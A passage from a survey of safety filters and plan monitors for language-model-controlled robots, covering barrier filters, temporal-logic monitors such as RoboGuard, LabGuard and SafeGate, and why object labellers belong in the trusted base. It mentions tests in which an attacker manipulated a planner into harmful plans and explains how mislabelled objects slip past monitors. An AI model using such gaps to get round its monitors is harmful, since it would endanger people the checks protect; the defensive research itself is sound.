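Brunke and colleagues tested the language model on a set of over 50 constraints that they had written down as correct. Precision is the share of generated constraints that are correct, and recall is the share of correct constraints that the model generates. A single prompt that asked for everything at once gave 29% precision and 78% recall. Separate prompts for each pair raised these to 60% and 99%. At those rates, for a home with 100 correct constraints, the separate prompts would generate about 165 constraints, 66 of them needless, and miss one correct constraint. The single prompt would generate about 270 and miss 22 correct ones. But the team adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on this set, so both figures may well be lower in an unfamiliar kitchen.

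In the main experiment, a person steered the real arm by remote control. Each method had 40 trajectories, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The figures are the average share of time the arm spent violating a constraint.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
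| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The last column, where every entry is zero, counts only violations of constraints that the system generated. If CLIP had labeled the laptop "tray", the language model would have identified no danger, the system would have created no region, and an arm that carried water straight across the keyboard would still have scored 0%. Needless constraints can inflate the violation rate. If two in five constraints were needless here too, part of the geometric filter's 41.9% was harmless movement.

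The column is good evidence that the optimisation works on real hardware with clumsy human commands, but much weaker evidence that the filter keeps laptops dry. The scenes were also static, apart from what the robot moved. If someone slides the laptop under the cup after the camera has mapped the table, the forbidden region stays where the laptop used to be. Tilting the cup appears not to count as leaving the semantically safe set, because the set's formula contains only the position of the hand.

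The filter also worked with diffusion policies, which are neural-network controllers trained on demonstrations. In a real kitchen, it stopped them from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. It did not slow operators down in a small user study, where they completed 132 bottle transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

### Rules that a person states

A language model that invents the rules can omit one or add dozens of needless ones. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) let people choose the rules instead. Their filter is for a robot that drives around a building. Anyone nearby can give the robot a rule at any time, such as "don't go under the standing desk" or "be quiet around the patient's bed". GPT-4o translates the sentence into a short form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum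 turning speed. A person can read this form more easily than the numbers inside a network.

Two segmentation networks then locate the object. The first can find almost anything by name but outlines it roughly. The second draws sharp outlines but doesn't connect them to the words in the rule, so the system keeps only the sharp outlines that overlap sufficiently with the rough ones. Each rule becomes a function l of the robot's state that is positive while the robot obeys the rule. For an exclusion zone, l is the distance to the object minus the buffer. For a speed limit, l is the limit minus the robot's speed. For "be extra careful near the stairs", l is the larger of these two values, so the robot can obey by keeping away or by moving slowly.

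Feng and colleagues replaced the barrier condition with a search over possible futures. The filter estimates

V = max over control sequences of (min over the next H steps of l)

If V is positive, at least one sequence of commands obeys every rule for H steps. The filter searches for one by sampling 50 sequences, simulating them, and refining the best one over two rounds. It passes the proposed command if it finds a safe continuation with enough margin, and otherwise follows the safest sequence found. A newly spoken rule doesn't require a new barrier function because the search only has to evaluate l.

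Feng and colleagues say they don't formally guarantee continued safety, because random sampling can miss a safe sequence and the simulation ends after H steps. They argue that the missing guarantee matters little for a robot that can stop quickly. Their simulated robot drove at up to 1.5 m/s and could brake at 3 m/s², so it could stop in half a second and less than 40 cm. The argument would not apply to an arm that has already started to pour.

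In simulated homes and gardens, the robot obeyed the rules in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule, compared with 0% to 80% with a purely geometric filter. It both obeyed the rules and reached the goal in 92% of runs with rules like "don't go beneath the table", but in only 60% with vague warnings such as "fruits can fall from the trees". In the other 40%, the robot ran out of time. Half of these failures happened because the perception module had marked too much space as forbidden, and half because the filter kept overriding the planner. The simulations assumed noise-free sensors and perfect knowledge of the robot's own state. Feng and colleagues report one office scene on real hardware, in which the robot went around the standing desk as instructed.

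They also gave GPT-4o 12 instructions, five times each. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Asking is better than filling in the form wrongly, but 12 instructions is a small sample. The design can't enforce a rule that nobody thinks to state, such as when a parent gives a rule about the crib but forgets one about the bleach.

### Rules inferred while the robot moves

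*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that needs neither a map made in advance nor a person to state the rules. As the robot drives, a VLM takes the camera image and outputs short expressions such as ON(floor) for places the robot may go and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) for places it may not. The operator NEAR covers solid objects, and BETWEEN covers gaps such as the space between cones in a line.

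A segmentation network finds the named things in the image, and the system subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones. It then uses depth readings to project the result onto a floor grid with cells 20 cm wide. The system counts the safe and unsafe observations of each cell and treats the cell as safe if at least half were safe. The function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, negative outside it. A barrier filter with α(h) = 0.25h limits how fast h can decrease, so a robot heading straight for the edge at its top speed of 0.35 m/s starts to slow down 1.4 metres away.

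The conversion to geometry is rough in places. AROUND uses a 50-pixel kernel to add a border of about 25 pixels around an object's outline. With the simulated camera, that border is about 27 cm wide for a sign three metres away and 64 cm for one seven metres away, so the buffer's real width depends on how far the robot was from the sign when it saw it.

In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues ran 30 tasks in which the planner headed for a contextual hazard, such as a coned-off area or a spot within a metre of a working forklift, and 30 harmless tasks. CORE succeeded in 93.3% of the hazardous runs and 96.6% of the harmless ones. A version that generated its rules before observing the site succeeded in 16.6% and 93.3%, respectively, and a geometric filter in 0% and 100%. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 runs of each kind. In one simulated hospital run, the VLM listed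 a trash can and a table but left out a wet floor sign that was plainly visible in the image. It succeeded at the same task in the other four runs.

CORE also comes with a probabilistic guarantee, which states that the probability of the robot ever entering an unsafe region is at most δ. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The robot starts with no unsafe region within a radius R.
- In all but a share γ of contexts, each new look detects an undetected unsafe region at distance r with a probability of at least m(r). This probability falls with distance, stays strictly between 0 and 1 within sensing range, and is zero beyond it.
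- The robot gathers enough looks for its speed. Formally, the expected value of c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest undetected region and c and ℓ are constants that the designer chooses, stays at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ.
- An update of the map never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe at a stroke, so perception has to find each hazard before the robot enters it.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested their VLM on 100 images from their test environments. It identified unsafe regions 85% of the time, and they used 75% as a cautious lower bound. The VLM takes about three seconds per answer, so it can check the scene three times while the robot travels four metres at 0.35 m/s. If each check has an independent 25% chance of missing an unsafe region, all three miss it about 1.6% of the time (0.25³). The theorem also accounts for late detections, and the published certificate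 is δ = 0.1, so at least 90% of trajectories should be safe.

The weak point is the assumption that the VLM's errors are independent. If the VLM doesn't understand what a wet floor sign means, it will miss the sign at four metres and again at two. The share γ accounts for such contexts, and the main text sets aside a third of the allowed risk for it. But the appendix that derives the certificate sets γ to zero, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge there that this isn't conservative. In the worst case they describe, the VLM always fails in a quarter of contexts and works almost perfectly in the rest, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 75%. The VLM's actual behaviour is probably somewhere between independent errors and this worst case. It found the hospital sign in four runs out of five, and in its other failures it gave the right answer too late.

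The calibration also covers only part of the system. It measures whether the VLM writes the right expressions, but most failures on the real robot came from the next stage, which put constraints in the wrong place or failed to detect the objects. The certificate counts looks taken from four metres or less, while the implementation discards measurements taken from closer than three. A robot that approaches from far away still gets several useful looks between seven and three metres, but one that turns a corner and finds the hazard four metres ahead may get only one.

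### Learning the safe set itself

All the designs so far need a shape or a distance, and a spill or a wobbling stack of plates has no obvious one. Latent safety filters learn the boundary of the safe set from experience instead. A neural network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network learns a value V(z) that is negative when failure has become inevitable. The training target comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory:

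V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the current state, f(s, a) is the state that follows from action a, and h is negative in states that are already failures. The value V(s) is the lowest value of h along the best available path from s. For the speeding car two feet from a wall, h is still positive but V is already negative.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) first tests the idea on a simulated car with one obstacle, where a numerical method gives a reference answer. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the forbidden states during operation. The user supplies an image of what to avoid, and the filter treats every latent state similar enough to that image as a failure. *Your Model Already Knows* reads the attention of the controller it guards instead of using a separate interpreter.

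In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), the user states the constraint in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The language and vision part of π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns the words, two camera views and the arm's posture into one list of 2,048 numbers. A learned critic then scores each proposed action, and the filter allows the action if its score exceeds a small margin. Otherwise, the filter samples alternatives and, from those the critic accepts, chooses the one closest to the proposed action. One critic handles all the constraints within a task and does not need retraining for a new sentence.

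The results are modest. In 50 simulated scenes where an arm had to move a block past obstacles, the filter cut collisions with the named objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but it also cut task completion from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, it cut collisions from 84% to 72% and the share of dirt removed from 62% to 6%. The filter did better at making the arm pick up coloured blocks in a prescribed order. With three blocks, the arm got the order right in 80% of runs with the filter and in none without it, though the test was set up to mislead the unguarded controller.

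Poor vision explains only part of this. When the filter received exact object positions from the simulator instead of images, the robot still collided in 46% of the block-moving runs and 48% of the wiping runs. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee the constraints. The critic is an approximation, so it may accept an unsafe action, and unlike the design with the laptop, this one has no later stage backed by a proof.

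Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter responds to the words or just avoids everything. They placed two objects in the scene, named one as forbidden, and steered the arm towards each in turn. In the block-moving scenes, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. If every failure to reach the permitted object counts as a false alarm, the detection rate was 74% and the false alarm rate 26%, a difference of 48 percentage points. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the detection rate was 48% and the false alarm rate 40%. That difference of 8 points is close to zero, which is what a monitor with no access to meaning would score on matched pairs.

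During training, something has to supply h by deciding which states count as failures. Tabbara and colleagues hoped to use VLMs for this and tested eleven on 500 images, half of which contained a violation such as contact with a forbidden object. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, and it recognised 56% of the violations and raised false alarms on 5% of the other images. Two models recognised no violations. The experiments therefore took h from distances in the simulator, and language was used only to select the object to which an ordinary geometric rule applied.

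## Monitors that check a robot's plan against written safety rules

Barrier filters and latent filters correct a robot's motion many times a second. If the controller is a planner, a monitor can instead reject a forbidden step while the plan is still text. To do this, the monitor needs rules that a program can apply to a sequence of steps.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It starts from simple facts, called propositions, each of which is true or false after every step, such as "the robot is in room 3". The rule "never enter room 3" becomes

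G ¬in(room3)

Here ¬a means that a does not hold, G a means that a holds at every step, F a means that a holds at some step, and a U b means that a holds until b does.

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a monitor for household robots from such formulas. One of their rules, "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge", has the form

¬holding(pie) U in(fish, fridge)

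The standard definition of U also requires b to happen eventually, so a robot that never touched the pie or the fish would break this rule. Some other rules of the same kind use the weaker operator W, which allows the robot to leave both alone.

Software converts each formula into an automaton, a small set of states with instructions for moving between them. The automaton for the pie rule needs three:

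- Waiting: the fish is not in the fridge yet, and the robot has not picked up the pie.
- Released: the fish has gone into the fridge, and the rule no longer restricts anything.
- Violated: the robot picked up the pie while waiting. No later action leads out of this state.

Before each action, the monitor predicts which facts the action would change and which state the automaton would enter as a result. If that state is "violated", the monitor rejects the action and requests another from the planner. No single action can break a rule like "close the fridge if you have ever opened it", because the robot can always close the fridge later. The monitor enforces that rule by preventing the robot from ending its task while the fridge is open.

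Yang, Raman and colleagues tried this on simulated household tasks with one to five rules each and GPT-4 as the planner. When they only put the rules in the planner's instructions, it followed them in 56% of runs. With the automaton and unreviewed formulas written by a language model, the robot followed the rules in 84% of runs in navigation tasks and 94% in tasks with objects. After experts checked the formulas, the robot followed the rules in every run. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, compliance was 34% with the planner alone and 100% with the automaton and checked formulas.

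Planners have improved since 2023, so the 56% is out of date. The 100% doesn't depend on the planner, but it requires the monitor to have the right facts. In the household tests, the simulator supplied the location and state of every object.

### RoboGuard and the private room

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboGuard, which starts from general rules such as "do not harm others" and "don't block exits", so a household doesn't need an expert to write a formula for each room. The robot maintains a map of labelled objects and regions. A second language model, separate from the planner, takes the rules and the map, reasons step by step in writing, and produces temporal-logic constraints for that place. If the map shows a person in the hallway, for example, the model can infer that the robot shouldn't block the hallway. This model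 never receives the user's instructions, so a user who gets the planner to produce a harmful plan can't directly influence the constraints.

Suppose a household adds the rule "do not enter private rooms". RoboGuard would handle it roughly as follows.

1. The map lists a hallway, a kitchen and room 3, and places a bed and a wardrobe in room 3.
2. The second model infers that room 3 is a bedroom and therefore private, and writes G ¬in(room3).
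3. A user asks about some papers, and the planner proposes "go to the hallway, go to room 3, inspect the desk".
4. The automaton reaches its "violated" state at the second step.
5. RoboGuard searches for a plan that satisfies the constraint and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted. Here, the robot goes to the hallway and stops.

The search has to use the map's connections as well as the words of the plan. If the only way to the laundry leads through room 3, the plan "go to the laundry" breaks the constraint even though it doesn't mention the room.

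The theorem behind RoboGuard is that the resulting plan always satisfies the generated constraints, provided that some plan can, and violates the user's preferences no more than necessary. This holds because the search considers only plans that the automaton accepts, whatever the planner writes.

"Safe" in this theorem means that a plan satisfies the generated specification. If the map labels the bedroom "office", or the second model doesn't classify a bedroom as private, the specification places no constraint on room 3, and a robot that walks in on somebody getting dressed there still counts as safe. If the specification is empty, every plan counts as safe. The theorem therefore removes the need to trust the planner but requires trust in the model that writes the constraints. Nobody can verify that model either, and it may belong in the trusted computing base.

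Keeping that model away from users also prevents it from receiving their spoken instructions. The woman who calls the robot in on Monday and sends it away on Tuesday would have to give or withdraw her permission through the map, perhaps with a switch beside the door that sets a "do not disturb" mark.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on real hardware, under a worst case in which an attacker had manipulated the planner into proposing harmful actions, such as injuring people or blocking emergency exits. They also gave the robot harmless tasks. The published version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* reports that RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from over 92% to below 3%, with no loss of performance on safe plans. The 2025 preprint gave the figures as 92.3% and under 2.5%. Because the attacks were meant to make the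 planner misbehave, the starting rate does not show how often a planner does so in ordinary use. The reduction is still impressive, at least for hazards that the general rules plainly cover.

### How a translation goes wrong

RoboGuard's second model has to interpret the rule for this building and then write it correctly in logic. Even translating a requirement into logic is hard. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no worked examples, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one error, it read "unless" as a plain negation when the requirement meant "until a condition occurs".

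A household rule shows how much can depend on that word. Take "stay out of the bedroom unless someone calls for help", which a model might translate in either of these ways:

- G (in(bedroom) → call). The robot may be in the bedroom only at moments when somebody is calling, so it has to leave as soon as the caller pauses for breath.
- ¬in(bedroom) W call. The robot stays out until the first call. After that the rule has expired, and the bedroom is open for good.

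The household wants the robot to come in after a call, stay until the person has had help, and then keep out again. Neither formula means this, but both are grammatical, and someone who doesn't read logic would probably accept either.

The translation into a formula can also get nouns wrong. In the Safety Chip paper's illustration of the pie rule, "fish" and "fridge" become salmon and freezer in the formula. That is correct if the salmon is the only fish in the kitchen and the speaker meant the freezer. In a kitchen with both appliances, the pie would stay off limits even after the robot put the salmon in the fridge.

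Newer models seem to do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate each of 15 requirements five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming viable assistants in a semi-automated process. One of their measures counts a requirement as solved if at least one of several attempts is right, which suits an engineer who can pick out the correct formula. A robot that writes its own constraints while it works has no engineer to do this, so only the accuracy of a single attempt matters for RoboGuard.

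The translator in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) builds a formula by answering a series of questions, each with a fixed set of answers, instead of generating free text. This should prevent malformed formulas, but a wrong answer still produces a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. On three benchmarks, the translator matched or beat the best language models that run locally, and used up to ten times less time and energy. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that nobody should accept specifications from a language model at face value, and that monitors for autonomous systems must still be built and enforced formally.

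### LabGuard: from a sentence to a blocked pour

In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) leave the language model less room for error. It fills in a form with six fields, and ordinary code does the rest. Their main example is a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of household bleach, so the danger is again chlorine gas. The completed form looks like this:

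| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination container must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A compiler rejects the form if a field contains a value that isn't allowed or a substance is missing from the compiler's registry. Otherwise, it uses the constraint type to select a ready-made check from a library. The chemical incompatibility check tests whether either substance is on the other's list of things to keep away from it.

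Suppose the controller now proposes to pour acid from a flask into a beaker. The action is tagged "pour", which the rule covers, so the check runs. It finds sodium hypochlorite listed as the beaker's contents and blocks the pour before it starts. No language model runs at this stage. But the check would not run if the motion had the wrong tag, so it also depends on the motion being tagged correctly.

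To train and test the translator, the team collected 203 rules from safety manuals, standard hazard statements, chemical references and experts, and expanded them into 812 annotated examples by paraphrasing. They tested it on rules from a type of source it had not seen in training. The best version, which combines a fine-tuned language model with hand-written rules for substance names, reproduced the condition field exactly in only 23.1% of cases.

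A monitor can still work with an imperfect condition field, because the check and the registry supply most of what the rule requires if the form has the right constraint type, substances and actions. The translator did better at identifying which actions a rule covers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 79.4 out of 100.

In simulated laboratory tasks, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes when the base translator, a language model without fine-tuning, produced the monitors. The rate was 23.8% with the best translator, which had fine-tuning and other improvements. The robots had a monitor in both cases, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of having a monitor. With a program that searched the rules for fixed text patterns and used no neural network, the rate was 34.2%, about ten percentage points higher than with the best translator.

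The safety layer logged these events, so a hazard for which it had no working rule could go uncounted. Yang, Ji and colleagues scored one test independently of the safety layer, a pouring task with a weak controller that they had set up to go wrong. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. A filter on joint limits and speeds, which requires no knowledge of chemistry, cut them to 0.9 by itself, so a geometric check accounted for most of the improvement in this chemistry laboratory test.

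The simulator also gave the chemical check the contents, volume and temperature of every container, so the monitor never had to identify a clear liquid. No real laboratory offers this information. To provide it, a laboratory would need a machine-readable label on each vessel and a record of every transfer, including those people make by hand. It would also need a policy for vessels without a reliable record, such as blocking the pour or first testing the liquid, for instance with a pH probe, which can distinguish bleach from water.

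Errors in such a record spread. LabGuard updates its list of contents after each pour it allows. If it lists a flask of bleach as water, it will also list every beaker the robot fills from that flask as water, and will allow the robot to pour acid into all of them.

### SafeGate: asking when there is no rule

RoboGuard and LabGuard enforce the rules they have. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) designed SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, to also detect dangers it has no rule for and ask a person about them. One of their example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter".

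A language model first lists the hazards, using the command alone, then adding the room, then the person. Each time, it checks for four kinds of harm: physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that remain after the task is done. It also lists relevant facts it doesn't have, such as the daughter's age. The system then matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote with the safety standard for personal care robots in mind. A template for burns, for example, has blanks for the hot object and the recipient, and conditions that prevent the burn.

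A fixed procedure that uses no language model then decides what to do with the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers to a person if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing, or if the language model is unsure about a critical hazard or about whether a severe one is preventable. Otherwise it authorises the command. In the coffee example, SafeGate should ask how old the daughter is.

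Once the system authorises a command, it fills in the templates to make a task contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold at every step; for example, the cup must stay upright. Guards must hold before a particular action; for example, the coffee must be cool enough before the robot hands it over. Abort conditions stop the robot at once, for instance if a child runs up to the arm. Before the robot moves, a verifier steps through the plan symbolically, tracking what the robot holds, which objects are hot or sharp, and how close people are. During execution, a runtime monitor checks the same conditions before and after each action. A violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot restart it.

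Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate's decision stage with two language models used alone, with RoboGuard, and with SELP, an earlier system that derives its constraints from the text of the command. The benchmark had 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
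| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands and only 6 of the 83 safe ones, a much better combination than any other system achieved. With 100 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. It did less well on ambiguous commands (last column), where the right response was to ask. SafeGate asked in fewer than a third of these cases, while GPT-4o by itself asked in nine out of ten. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate resolved others by reasoning, but the benchmark had labelled them as cases where the robot lacked information. Some of SafeGate's usefulness may therefore come from guessing where it should have asked.

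RoboGuard's 39% is much higher than the under 3% reported by its own developers, but the two tests used different hazards. The developers tested dangers named in RoboGuard's rules, such as blocked exits. Obi and colleagues included commands like "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", where the robot hasn't been told what is in the bottle. They also ran 30 hazardous scenes in a household simulator, in which the danger came from a combination of harmless things, from missing information, or from what the robot left behind. RoboGuard authorised 28 of them and SafeGate none.

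That comparison probably overstates SafeGate's performance. Obi and colleagues wrote the first version of the template library and also contributed the benchmark, so the library probably covers the benchmark's hazards better than those in an unfamiliar kitchen. The benchmark also tests only the decision to accept a command. Obi and colleagues report that the contracts and runtime monitor worked well on a real robot, but they give no figures.

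### Missing rules, mistranslated rules and misidentified objects

If a robot with such a monitor still pours acid into bleach, the error can have three sources:

- A missing rule: nobody wrote a rule that covers the case, or the system has no way to express it.
- A mistranslated rule: somebody wrote the right sentence, but the formula or form that the monitor uses means something else.
- A misidentified object: the monitor has the right rule and applies it to a beaker of bleach that its records list as water.

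LabGuard's developers replayed 70 scripted unsafe scenarios through the monitors in a test that separates missing rules from mistranslated ones. With the annotators' own forms, which ruled out translation errors, the monitors caught 54 scenarios. They missed the other 16 because the library had no suitable kind of check, such as one that tracks a reaction as it heats up. With the best translator's forms, the monitors caught 41, so mistranslation accounts for another 13 misses. The scripts supplied the state of the laboratory, so no misses came from misidentified objects. If each of the 41 catches had also depended on one identification by a recogniser that is right 95% of the time, about 39 would have remained. A check on two liquids needs two correct identifications, so it would fail more often.

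People can correct a mistranslated rule before the robot starts work, as the experts did for Safety Chip. This is practical for a fixed list of rules, but much less so for RoboGuard, which generates new constraints whenever the map changes. Missing rules are harder to find because a reviewer sees only the rules on the list. To catch them, SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards and stops when it finds one with no template, but this fails if the model misses the hazard.

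Reviewing the rules cannot prevent a robot from misidentifying an object, because the mistake can happen whenever the robot looks at a bottle. The published figures for Safety Chip, LabGuard and SafeGate reflect few or no such errors, since simulators, prepared maps and written scene descriptions provided the labels. These errors are also hard to notice afterwards, because the log would show a correct rule, a completed check and a beaker of water as the destination.

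## What must be trusted once the monitor interprets scenes

A proof that a monitor's code is correct does not show that the labels the code relies on are correct. To judge how much such a proof establishes, engineers need a list of everything the safety property depends on. Computer scientists worked out how to make such a list in the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

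### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the findings of a panel that advised the Air Force on this problem. The panel's central idea was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a table of permissions. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
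- Every access goes through it. If some programs may bypass it, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests that engineers can show to be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the operating system had to count as part of the monitor. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. By comparison, the seL4 kernel, which researchers verified in 2009, has about 8,700 lines of C (Webster, 2009, *Microkernels Again, and Mathematically Proving Safety and Reliability*). A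 theorem-proving program checked the proof that the kernel fully complies with its specification (The Engineer, *Safer software*).

The term "trusted computing base" grew out of this work. A set of components is a trusted base for a property if the property holds whenever those components work as specified, whatever all the other components do. A component belongs in the base if the property could fail once an adversary had rewritten that component. As Ammann (1994) points out in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, designers of security kernels assume that an adversary has rewritten all the software outside the kernel.

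What must be trusted depends on the property being monitored. An adversary who rewrites a robot's object recogniser can make the robot pour bleach into a glass, but cannot make its hand exceed a speed limit that the monitor enforces from joint encoders.

A component is trusted if the property depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will do its job. In this sense, a neighbour who holds your spare key is trusted whether or not he is honest, and a household that buys a robot with an untested recogniser trusts that recogniser completely.

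Anderson states that the reference monitor concept also presupposes positive identification of every user at all times, and leaves the means of identification to other measures. Files are easier to identify, because the operating system names them and keeps track of the names. A kitchen has no such record, so the monitor can't apply even a short table of permissions until something identifies the liquid in the robot's hand.

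### Properties that a small kernel can guarantee

Security kernels were successful enough that Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a small kernel could also guarantee safety. He concluded that it can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it must not do. For example, a kernel can stop a robot from entering a room, but it cannot prevent faults of omission, such as failing to call an ambulance or to warn a family about chlorine gas.

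A kernel is well suited to preventing faults of commission, such as pouring bleach into a glass or handing a knife to a small child. But a monitor that only blocks actions can also cause faults of omission. If the robot has put a pan of oil on a lit hob and the monitor blocks every further step, the pan stays on the heat.

Ammann spells out two conditions for a kernel of Rushby's type. First, the kernel must control the variables that appear in the safety property. Second, nothing that happens outside the kernel may make the property false. In symbols, the designer has to show that

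P(α) holds for every α in op*

where P is the property and op* is the set of all sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel.

Ammann's example is a traffic light. The source code of a controller can exceed ten megabytes, but the kernel only has to store the colour of each light and block dangerous changes, such as turning a light green before all conflicting directions have been red for long enough. The proof can succeed because the kernel sets the colours itself.

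Even in a traffic light, however, the kernel's variables may not match the lights on the street. A short circuit can light two conflicting greens while the kernel's record shows one of them as red. Traffic lights therefore have a separate hardware unit that checks the signals and can force the junction into a flashing mode. This unit has less information than the kernel. It accepts any combined yellow and red delay of at least 2.6 seconds, even at a junction where the traffic engineer has specified six.

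A kernel for a kitchen robot would need a variable such as "contents of this bottle". The kernel can store a value for it but cannot make that value true. Ammann's first condition then fails, and he states that a kernel by itself cannot guarantee such a property.

A designer can avoid the problem by changing the property to "the robot never pours anything labelled bleach into anything labelled drinking glass", which a small kernel can guarantee. RoboGuard's theorem about generated constraints and the barrier proof for the arm near the laptop both have this form. The household, however, cares about the bleach itself, so it must also trust that the labels are right. A pH probe could check the labels for a few liquids, much as the hardware unit checks the lamps, but no comparable instrument exists for "private" or "belongs to somebody's grandmother".

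### Why the labeller belongs in the trusted base

In this section, "the labeller" means the component that links things in the scene to the words in the rules. The argument that the labeller undermines a small, verifiable monitor is as follows.

1. The trusted base for a property contains every component whose fault could break the property.
2. A wrong label can break the property "the robot never pours bleach into a drinking glass".
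3. The labeller is therefore in the trusted base for that property.
4. A labeller that can name almost anything is, at present, a large neural network without a formal specification.
5. Engineers cannot verify a component that has no specification. The trusted base for this property is therefore neither small nor verifiable.

The definition in step 1 rightly includes the camera lens, the power supply and the person who refilled the bottle, though this may make it look too broad. Anderson's panel likewise had to assume that the hardware worked. But engineers have long experience of how power supplies fail, and having to trust other things too is no reason to leave out the labeller.

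Only some wrong labels are dangerous. If the labeller mistakes bleach for water, somebody may drink the bleach, but the opposite mistake only makes the robot refuse to pour a drink. Safety therefore requires only that the labeller never miss bleach, which is a weaker requirement than general accuracy.

In some designs, even a dangerous labelling error does no harm. If the robot may pour only from bottles whose barcodes are on an approved list, the neural network can mislabel the liquid without violating the property. The barcode reader, the list and the person who attaches the codes must then be trusted instead of the network. If there are two labellers and either can block a pour, an accident requires both to be wrong at once. The benefit depends on how often their errors coincide.

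The argument depends mainly on the claim that there is no formal specification. A one-line specification is enough for a sorting program like Sha's, but nobody has a comparable formula that is true of exactly those images that show a bottle of bleach. Researchers can specify narrower properties and prove them for some networks. One such property is that the label must not change when every pixel changes by less than 1%, but a network that consistently labels a bottle of bleach as water also has this property.

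Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain why this is a problem for certification as well as mathematics. Traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour and a well-defined operating context, and certifiers require a correct and complete specification before operation. An AI system in an open environment has no such specification, because nobody can list every situation in advance and the environment changes. Zheng and colleagues also describe scale and specification as severe obstacles to verifying large foundation models, and they advise against making the model the trusted core of a system. Faster verification software may eventually handle the scale, but it won't provide the missing specifications, such as a definition of bleach in terms of pixels.

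The argument is sound for current open-vocabulary labellers, but its conclusion would be better stated as "not verifiable", with "not small" as a secondary complaint. CLIP, the network that names objects in the robot arm's filter, has about 150 million to 430 million learned parameters in its common versions, compared with 8,700 lines of C. Size alone would not prevent verification, since a computer could easily check a telephone directory of 400 million entries against a correct record of each one. No such record exists for all the images the labeller's camera has yet to take, and a network a thousand times smaller would have the same problem.

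### A small enforcer and a narrow detector

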